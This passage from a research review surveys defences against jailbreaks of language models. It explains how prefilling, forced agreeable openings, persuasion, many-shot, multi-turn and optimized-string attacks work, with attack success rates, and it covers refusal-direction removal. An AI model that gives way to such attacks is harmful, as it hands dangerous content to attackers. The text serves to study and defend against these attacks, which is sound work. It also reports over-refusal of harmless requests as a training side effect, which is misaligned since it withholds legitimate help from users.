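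An attacker can exploit the same weakness by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's answer directly. Anyone running an open model can do this, and Anthropic offered it as a feature at the time. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer made the Llama 2 chat model continue harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

Ordinary training rarely covers situations where the model has already begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes answers that the model writes itself. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, the model seldom produces harmful continuations to penalize.

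Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so it learns less from the later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at the start of training, where $C$ is a constant.

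Real models only partly fit this assumption. In two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but apparently only to around 0.5. The gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to a token's own score is $-(1-p)$, so at $p=0.5$ it is still half its maximum size. This smaller gradient can explain why training affects early tokens more, but not why it would barely affect later ones.

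### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to make the protection deeper with 256 recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut off the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimizes

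$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the original model's own answers $y'$ to preserve its usual behavior. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples 80% of the weight.

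| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized string | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Training on 256 safety examples brought the success rate of prefilling attacks below a 5% target. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test uses ordinary instructions, so it wouldn't measure over-refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Meta had also already safety-trained the model, and one that had never learned to refuse might need more examples.

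Prefilling is also only one attack of this type. Another is a prompt that instructs the model to begin with an agreeable opening. If the model follows the instruction, it ends up in much the same position as a prefilled model, so recovery training should help. Recovery training needs separate tests against role play and rules that forbid refusal.

The protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' examples. A method that needed no further training achieved refusal rates above 95% on most well-aligned models. These models can apparently still detect harm that far into an answer, even when they don't refuse.

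Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal could make the model continue with harmful content, even after many tokens of refusing. They then tried several random insertions for each example and trained the model to return to its refusal from the worst one. This training improved resistance to such insertions and remained competitive against prefilling and several common jailbreaks.

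Methods other than recovery examples may also achieve this depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO. On average across three models, this version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

Other results are much weaker. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested prefilling on Qwen3 8B with 384 harmful prompts. Prefilling still worked 44.5% of the time after training meant to deepen the model's alignment, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% after existing methods for preserving safety. The amount of training needed to stop prefilling depends on the model and the training method, so the figure of 256 examples does not apply generally.

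### Stopping partway through an answer

Recovery training teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, but the harmful beginning stays in the answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) introduced a special token that lets the model discard everything it has written and start again. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) let the model return to any earlier point instead, so it can remove a harmful passage and keep the good text before it.

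*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) develops this further by having the model write one token that names the kind of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete. The software around the model then removes that text before the user sees it.

For the supervised stage, Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where the model should return to and how it should continue. In the reinforcement learning stage, another language model judged each answer and assigned a reward:

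| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |

Once the model has written something harmful, it always does better by trying to correct it than by leaving it in place, even if the correction fails.

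An attack that places harmful material after a harmless beginning succeeded 68–81% of the time on the original Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models and 3–7% of the time after training. Reinforcement learning without the rewards for correction lowered the rate only to 61–72%. For harmful requests from a dataset of chatbot conversations, without the inserted material, the rate fell from 24–28% to 1–2%.

Most of that second improvement came from the model deleting harmful text after writing it. When Sel and colleagues prevented a trained model from using the deletion tokens, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Someone running an open model could also block those tokens, or read the text before the software removes it, so the method suits models that users can reach only through a developer's service.

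The supervised stage used 300,000 examples, over a thousand times as many as Qi and colleagues' recovery set, and each model took about 800 GPU hours to train. Scores on four capability tests hardly changed.

Sel and colleagues also report large gains against optimized strings and varied sampling settings. But the four rates they give for before training are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama 2, and Sel and colleagues used newer models in their other experiments. The before and after figures may therefore come from different models.

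### Ranking the sources of instructions

Another approach is to teach the model whose instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message above the user's messages, and those above the output of tools such as web search. The paper trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to ignore or refuse those that conflicted with them.

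The training data deliberately included no jailbreaks, yet robustness to them rose by more than 30%. The priority ranking can't easily explain this, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest priority. The model may instead have learned to reject text that looks like an attack. They also found that the model refused harmless requests more often when these appeared inside jailbreak prompts, a side effect that would fit this explanation.

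Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking rule formally. Let $A_0$ contain every possible answer, and let $S_i$ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from source $i$, counting down from the highest-ranked source. Then

$$A_i=A_{i-1}\cap S_i$$

unless no answer is left in that set, in which case source $i$ changes nothing and $A_i=A_{i-1}$.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one.

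Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini this rule on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only in a certain format. A second model without safeguards kept writing conflicting instructions and testing them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and a short program checked each answer. The team left out jailbreaks because a program can't grade them objectively.

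The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models on these tasks and let them refine their attacks as often as they liked. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, despite averaging 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. The tasks were not harmful requests, so these figures measure obedience to the ranking rather than resistance to jailbreaks. On a separate set of safety-sensitive conversations, with a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

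The training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT questions from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the part of the training data that penalized needless refusals lowered the helpfulness score on the safety conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

The safety policy matters because it is a higher-ranked instruction that the jailbreak can conflict with. Suppose the system message doesn't mention safety, and a single user message contains a harmful request and a demand for an agreeable opening. The two instructions have the same rank and don't contradict each other, so under the rule the model should comply with both. The jailbreak conflicts instead with the model's safety training, which has no rank because it isn't a message. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with earlier instructions, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats them as failures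 of the hierarchy only when they do.

Even a written policy may not settle whether a model should obey a demand to begin its response agreeably. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the conflicting parts of a user's prompt and to help with the rest. An agreeable opening is harmless in itself, so a model that follows this principle could write one and then have to refuse at a point where refusal is unlikely. Recovery training addresses this problem.

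*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains on more direct clashes, using DPO on pairs of text-processing instructions where the model can't carry out both as intended. This improved obedience to the instruction hierarchy with little change in general performance, but each pair still had one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message.

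Not all models learn to rank their sources, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the user over the system message. Llama 3.1 8B usually favoured the user, but adjusting its activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% on four conflicts. The study only covered conflicts over formatting, wording or style, and models may handle safety conflicts differently.

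### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment teaches a model a written safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models this way. OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful, added the relevant policy to each prompt, and collected the model's reasoning and answers. It then removed the policy from the prompts and used supervised fine-tuning on this data to teach the model to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that was given the policy.

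OpenAI reports that the resulting o1 model refused more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and fewer harmless requests, but it gives no figures for individual attacks. Its main example combines both types of jailbreak by encoding a request in ROT13 and telling the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, recognized the trick and refused. However, such reasoning did not reliably stop requests phrased in the past tense.

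Reasoning could help against forced openings because the model makes its decision before it starts the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision first. This spread the effect of the training over the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens. But overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so an attacker who can write that part of the output may still be able to get an unsafe reply.

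Training can require little data. *STAR-1* (2025) paired 41,000 requests with safety policies, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning and answers, and used only about 1,000 examples for training. The quality of the model that writes the reasoning also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models responded more safely to the training prompts.

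Recent results are strong, but they don't give separate figures for role play, demands about how the reply begins, or rules against refusing. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models with verifiable rewards, reports that its model resisted an average of 97.33% of attacks from optimized strings and two automated prompt searches, PAIR and TAP. On the WildJailbreak prompt set, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's defence rate from 84% to 100%.

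Reasoning also creates new points at which training can fail. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models identified harmful prompts and seemed set to refuse for most of their reasoning, but their tendency to refuse dropped sharply just before the answer began.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies recovery training to the model's reasoning. The training starts the model with unsafe reasoning about harmful requests and overcautious reasoning about harmless ones, and rewards it for overriding both, so it practices abandoning needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Answer-Then-Check training, described in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), instead has the model draft an answer and check it before replying.

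A fixed policy can also become outdated as attacks change. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) cites requests that attackers disguise as education or fiction, and has the model write a new guideline for each attack pattern and then train on it. This should help, but only after developers have seen an attack.

### Persuasive justifications

Some prompts give the model a reason to help instead of restricting how it can answer. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), prompts that used human persuasion techniques worked more than 90% of the time on undefended models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested six open models and found success rates from 27.7% for Llama 2 to 71.7% for Vicuna.

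None of the training methods above targets persuasion directly, so we don't know how much training would stop it. The 2024 study tested defences adapted to persuasion, including changes to the system prompt, and found that they also helped against other attacks. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from a system prompt how many training examples would have the same effect.

Persuasion is probably harder to train against than a forced opening. A forced opening makes refusal an unlikely continuation, while a justification may change whether the model classifies the request as harmful, as Chua and colleagues found for PAIR's rewritten requests. Many real users also have good reasons for asking about dangerous subjects, and the model usually can't check them. The training data would therefore need genuine justifications alongside false ones, and some of these would look identical.

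### Does the problem lie in the objective?

Qi and colleagues' recovery experiment is good evidence against the strongest version of Wei and colleagues' claim that the conflict lies in the training objective itself. They started from a pretrained model and gave 80% of the weight to preserving its normal answers, yet the success rate of prefilling attacks fell below 5%. In the log-odds formula, their examples taught the model a reward gap large enough to outweigh the low reference odds.

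What the training covered seems to have mattered more than whether its aims conflicted. In Sel and colleagues' comparison, for example, penalizing harmful answers did little until the training also rewarded corrections. GPT-5-Mini's results add to the evidence that a model can learn to resolve conflicts between instructions without losing much general ability.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Wei and colleagues asked what it would take to resolve the problem fully, and none of these methods does that. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, whose weights stayed fixed, the attack success rate started low but kept climbing. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces unsafe behavior that survives training back to the base model, as one would expect if training reweights the model's original answers without removing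 any.

Developers also want to keep some of the conflict between a model's goals, because a useful model can play a villain in a story and follow instructions about tone or opening words. Role-play attacks exploit these abilities. Teaching a model to ignore such instructions would take little training, but it would produce more refusals like Claude v1.3's response to a question about a mythical creature.

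## What does it take to train against long, multi-turn and computer-optimized attacks?

Many-shot, multi-turn and optimized attacks fit the two-way split poorly, and examples of them are harder to make. A many-shot prompt can be as long as a short novel, the later messages of a multi-turn attack depend on the model's earlier replies, and an optimized string has to be found by computer search.

### The power law behind many-shot attacks

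In a many-shot attack, each invented exchange added to the prompt makes a harmful answer more likely. For $n$ exchanges, the power law that Anil and colleagues found is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ exchanges})\big]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

Lower values mean the attack is more likely to work. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value falls as exchanges are added, and $K$ is a floor it can't fall below, however many exchanges are added. If $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, and $C$ determines its intercept and $\alpha$ its slope.

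Safety training could raise $C$ or lower $\alpha$, with very different effects on long prompts. If $K=0$, the left side falls to a level $\ell$ after $(C/\ell)^{1/\alpha}$ exchanges. The table uses invented values to show how many exchanges make a particular harmful answer 50% likely, which corresponds to $\ell=\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Chance with one exchange | Exchanges needed for a 50% chance |
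|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 133 |
| Higher intercept | 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001% | 533 |
| Gentler slope | 8 | 0.25 | 0.03% | 17,700 |
| No slope | 8 | 0 | 0.03% | No number is enough |

Doubling $C$ makes the one-exchange attack about 3,000 times less likely to work, so a test with short prompts would show a huge improvement. But the attacker can get the original success rate back by using four times as many exchanges. Halving $\alpha$ doesn't make the one-exchange attack any less likely to work, but it increases the number of exchanges the attacker needs by a factor of more than 100.

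Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. They then trained on many-shot attacks directly, using prompts with up to ten exchanges and harmless final answers, and tested with up to 30 exchanges. The intercept rose again and the slope barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result, even when half of the training prompts were many-shot. The floor $K$ did not change much either.

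A higher intercept may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but attackers can lower the intercept again by combining attacks. When Anil and colleagues added a competing-objectives attack to each invented exchange, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. They also found steeper slopes in larger models, which learn faster from examples in the prompt.

### Can training flatten the slope?

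*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning can reduce a model's vulnerability to these attacks. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. The attack prompts contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges in which the assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Each attack example ended with the model behaving properly. Half of them put the invented dialogue inside a single user message with made-up speaker labels, since a developer can strip the real labels from user input. The training set also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve conversational ability and in-context learning.

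The tests used the longest attacks that reliably fit in the prompt, which were 48 exchanges long for most test sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4% of the original model's answers appropriate on the insult test and 56% to 79% on three sets of harmful questions. After fine-tuning, the figures were 96% to 100%. Two of the question sets came from sources that the training data had not used.

The slope was flat or slightly reversed on three of the four test sets. On the fourth, longer prompts still helped the attacker, and the study projects that attacks would start to work again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192 tokens available in the experiment, but far fewer than the 10 million that some models could already accept when Anil and colleagues published their results in 2024.

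*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes its better result to the examples with made-up speaker labels, without which the protection did not extend beyond the training set. Prompt length could also explain the result. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten exchanges and tested on up to three times as many, while the later study trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. A flat trend within the range of lengths used in training is little evidence of what happens with longer prompts. Training on up to 48 exchanges and testing on several hundred would show whether prompt length explains the difference.

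The side effects were small. Over-refusal fell on a sample of 200 hard prompts from OR-Bench, and the model learned a new task from examples in its prompt as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality marked out of 10, went from 7.85 to 7.73, which could be chance. The one clear loss was in long harmless conversations, where judges comparing the two models' answers side by side preferred the original model's more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, which the study attributes to a lack of variety in the harmless training data.

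Training against many-shot attacks mainly requires computation. The data is easy to produce because a program can assemble prompts from existing questions and answers. But 4,000 examples of up to 8,192 tokens can add up to 33 million tokens. If training protects only against prompts no longer than the training examples, a model that reads a million tokens would need examples over a hundred times as long.

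Developers can also add written warnings to the prompt, which requires no training. When Anil and colleagues placed warnings before and after a prompt with 205 exchanges, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61% to 2%. They did not test how the warnings affect harmless requests.

### Why single-turn refusals may not cover a conversation

In a conversation, the model responds to the whole history, including its own earlier replies, but single-turn safety data covers only histories with one message. In a gradual attack, the final message may just ask the model to expand on something it wrote earlier, so it need not resemble any harmful request in the training data. Broomfield and colleagues built multi-turn attacks with the same meaning as single-turn ones and found that the change in structure alone led to different safety outcomes.

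*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, a model's success on single prompts guarantees nothing about conversations. Two models can have the same training loss on single-turn data while one replies unsafely at every later turn and the other never does. Small risks also accumulate over turns, as they do over repeated attempts, so a failure chance of at least 5% per turn becomes at least 40% over ten turns.

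They then ask when single-turn training would carry over. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation is

$$\text{risk}\le\Big[1-\rho\big(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\big)\Big]B+L$$

$B$ is the total risk the original model would have at the points the conversation passes through. A share $\rho$ of this risk lies at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Training has made unsafe tokens at least $e^{\Delta}$ times less likely on those examples, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the match between conversation and example can distort the probabilities. $L$ is any increase in risk elsewhere.

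Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 100 times less likely on the matching examples, these matches cover 80% of the risk, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $L$ is zero. The bound is then about 26% of $B$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2.5 instead, the bound is larger than $B$, so the same training doesn't guarantee any reduction. Single-turn data can therefore be enough, but only if the model treats a harmful goal in a conversation much as it treats the same goal in a single request, which the theorem has to assume. $B$ is also measured on the trained model's conversations, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the trained model is safer than the original model was on its own conversations.

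### Multi-turn protection from 400 single requests

Li and colleagues tested several training methods on the same 400 single-turn examples. Each example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer and a rejected one. The table gives the average ASR on Llama 3.1 8B over seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapt to the model's replies.

| Training | Average multi-turn ASR | Hours on one H200 GPU |
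|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.3% | 1.13 |
| DPO | 58.9% | 1.53 |
| DPO with TRACE's token weights | 41.3% | 1.56 |
| Full TRACE method | 27.1% | 2.98 |

The two standard methods achieved almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from changing which tokens of the safe answer the training emphasizes. To find these tokens, TRACE compares the original model with a copy whose refusal direction someone has removed. Token $j$ of the safe answer gets the score

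$$r_j=\log\pi_{\text{original}}(y_j)-\log\pi_{\text{refusal removed}}(y_j)$$

which is large when the token depends on the model's ability to refuse. Each token also gets partial credit for the tokens after it, through $G_j=r_j+\lambda G_{j+1}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and tokens with a high $G_j$ count for more in training. This matters because the words that start a refusal often look unremarkable on their own. With $\lambda=0$, which ignores later tokens, the full method's average ASR was 43.6% instead of 27.1%.

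The full method also lowers the probability of other likely tokens at selected points in the rejected answer, so that the model can't switch to different harmful wording. It penalizes large gradients to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

The improvement came with more over-refusal, as refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting lowered this to 12.2%, with an attack success rate of 31.3%. MMLU scores fell by about one point.

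These results need confirmation, because the paper lists identical multi-turn attack success rates for the original Llama 3.1 8B and the original Qwen 3.5 27B on all seven attacks. At least one of those rows must be wrong. The comparison between trained versions of Llama doesn't depend on either row.

### Training on whole conversations

The more direct approach is to train on multi-turn attacks. *MUSE* (2025) uses a tree search to generate attack conversations and takes its safety training data from BeaverTails, a public dataset. *ShallowDefend* compares MUSE's training method, a form of DPO, with other methods using the same data for each.

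Half of that data is attack conversations from five families, including Crescendo, and the other half is harmless conversations of similar length and form. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, which has only 520, and each training request was used with only one attack family, so there were probably hundreds of attack conversations.

ShallowDefend's own method uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write a decision before each reply. One version rewards the model when its decision at the final turn matches the conversation's label. Another bases the reward on a classifier's judgment of the final reply. The researchers also had to limit the length of each reply, because the model had learned to use up its token allowance on long answers to the easy early messages and never reached the hard ones.

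The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two attack collections not used in training, MultiBreak and the 537 human attacks described in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

| Training on the same conversations | MultiBreak ASR | Human attacks ASR | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
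| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.0% | 44.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 53.3% | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| MUSE's method | 25.8% | 54.7% | 8.4% | 33.2% |
| Decision first, known label | 3.4% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Decision first, classifier | 0.8% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

Both versions of the new method bring MultiBreak below a 5% target, but neither gets close to that target on the human attacks. These figures are probably optimistic, because the tests replayed fixed messages, while a real attacker would respond to the model's replies.

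The standard methods seem to benefit more from training on conversations than on single requests. Li and colleagues used the same human attacks on the same base model, and supervised fine-tuning on single-turn data left the ASR at 70.4%, slightly above where it started. With the conversation data here, it fell by 17 points. Yet TRACE reached 22.8% on these attacks without any multi-turn data, lower than any result in the table. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and training sets, but it suggests that conversation data isn't strictly necessary and that what the training rewards matters at least as much.

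The main drawback of training against multi-turn attacks is over-refusal. A few hundred examples and a few hours of training can substantially reduce attack success, and average scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed. But the most protective version in the table refuses half of the harmless XSB prompts. On Qwen3 8B, the version with known labels cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the human attacks from 77.7% to 24.8%, but raised XSB refusals from 15.6% to 56.8%.

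Adding more harmless conversations reduced over-refusal only marginally, whereas ordinary conversations reduced it a lot in the past-tense experiment. The harmless conversations in ShallowDefend's data resemble the attacks in length and form but come from a general chat dataset, so probably few of them concern subjects that sound dangerous. Conversations that build up to a sensitive but legitimate question would probably do more to teach the model to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

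### Adversarial training as a search inside training

Optimized strings present another problem, because a dataset of old strings soon stops representing the attack. Adversarial training deals with this by searching for new strings as the model changes. For a harmful request $x$ and the current weights $\theta$, the inner step looks for the string $s$ that makes a harmful opening most likely:

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\big[-\log\pi_\theta(\text{harmful opening}\mid x,s)\big]$$

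The outer step then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the string, while still answering harmless requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$:

$$\min_\theta\ a\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x,s^*)\big]+(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The number $a$ sets the balance between the two aims. After each update, the old string may stop working, so the search has to resume.

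The inner step takes most of the compute because text is made of separate tokens, so a trainer can't move a token slightly in a useful direction. GCG, the search method from Zou and colleagues, has to try many substitutions and run the model on each. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) saves some compute by keeping a pool of strings and improving them during training, instead of starting each search from nothing, but it still needs thousands of model runs per training step.

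Continuous methods avoid the search over tokens. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can be changed by any amount. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) adds a small disturbance to the embeddings and uses gradients to make it as harmful as possible. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to activations deeper in the network. Neither disturbance has to correspond to text anyone could type, so the model may be trained against attacks that no user can carry out.

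### Removing the refusal feature during training

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) almost entirely eliminate the inner search. Their method, ReFAT, builds on the refusal direction. They found that four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, push activations away from this direction, and that restoring it disabled most of the attacks. Removing the direction therefore imitates an attack with little compute.

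During training, ReFAT takes the activation $h$ for a harmful request and removes its component along the refusal direction $\hat r$ (scaled to length 1):

$$h\leftarrow h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)$$

The method removes the refusal direction from some harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway, which forces the model to rely on other signs of harm. It leaves the direction in place for the remaining harmful requests and all harmless ones. Since the direction shifts as the weights change, the method recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless XSTest prompts that sound risky.

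The table shows their comparison on Llama 3 8B. A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes gradients. The "direct removal" column gives the ASR when an attacker with access to the model's internals removes the refusal direction at test time.

| Training | Forward / backward passes per step | GCG | PAIR | Direct removal | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
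| None | – | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 / 1 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 / 6 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| CAT | 11 / 11 | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| LAT | 11 / 11 | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 / 1 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |

Ordinary refusal training did not help against optimized strings, so training has to include some form of attack. The attack doesn't have to be realistic. Methods that disturb embeddings or activations resisted GCG better than R2D2, which trains on actual GCG strings, and they used a tiny fraction of the compute. R2D2 also refused harmless requests most often.

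Yu and colleagues say ReFAT uses 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but this counts only forward passes. If backward passes count equally, the ratio is about 1,000. The LAT figures come from a model trained by other researchers, so its training data may have been different. ReFAT's training also included XSTest prompts, which makes that test easier, even though the test prompts were new.

None of these methods met a 5% target against GCG, on Llama or on the two other models tested. The strings that still beat ReFAT often made the model answer in another language or in slang, whereas Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from English instructions. In those cases, a string meant to force an agreeable opening in effect became an attack that uses an unfamiliar form. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the direction from more varied instructions.

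The main drawback of training against optimized strings by searching over tokens is the computation it requires. Continuous methods and ReFAT avoid most of that computation, and in this comparison they didn't reduce general ability much. ReFAT lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.9 to 65.2.

### Do the training strings have to be as long as the attack?

Longer adversarial strings give an attacker more options and take longer to find during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training strings can be much shorter than the attacks they protect against. To resist strings of length $M$, it should be enough to train on strings whose length grows like $\sqrt M$.

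Their theorem concerns a much simpler system than a language model. A transformer with one layer and linear attention sees $N$ examples of a linear relationship in its prompt and has to predict a further value. An attacker adds $M$ more examples at the end and may disturb each one by a limited amount. If the system trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ disturbed examples and later faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its worst-case error is at most

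$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each example. Only the last term depends on the attack's length. If the attack becomes four times as long, $M_{\text{test}}^2$ grows 16-fold, and doubling $M_{\text{train}}$ cancels the increase.

The proof assumes that neither length grows faster than the original prompt, that each disturbance is large (about $\sqrt d$), and that training starts from particular weights and runs forever. The training it analyzes also minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. The result describes how the lengths scale, so a developer can't use it to conclude that training on 11 tokens is enough to defend against 120. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could follow a different pattern.

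Experiments on five open models give the rule some support. Fu and colleagues trained with GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked with strings of up to 120 tokens. When the attack was also GCG, the ASR rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With two other string attacks, the relationship held for only some models. A high correlation doesn't prove the square root, because the ASR would presumably also correlate with this ratio under many other formulas in which it rises with attack length and falls with training length.

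Whatever the exact formula, training on 20-token strings lowered the ASR by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token attacks. On Llama 3 8B it took 13.1 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for 5 tokens and 20.2 hours for 50. All five models became less useful by a standard comparison test, although their answers still beat Davinci003's about half the time or more. Davinci003 is a low bar, since it is an OpenAI model from 2022.

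The rule does not seem to extend to many-shot attacks, even though the theorem is about examples in a prompt. Anil and colleagues found that training on ten exchanges did not stop longer prompts from becoming more effective. One possible reason is that the theorem assumes training against the worst disturbance available at each step, whereas their supervised training used a fixed set of attack prompts.

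### Training with no attack strings at all

Attackers often optimize a string on an open model and then use it on a different one. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop this narrower threat by making a model represent harmful prompts differently from how other models do.

The method needs very little data or computation. The training set has 30 harmful prompts, 500 passages of ordinary text and 200 harmless prompts that sound risky, with no attack strings. Training adds a small set of weights and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU. It lowers a similarity score between the model and a fixed second model, the anchor. The score is high when both models treat the same prompts as alike. Other terms in the loss pull harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and keep the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to the original.

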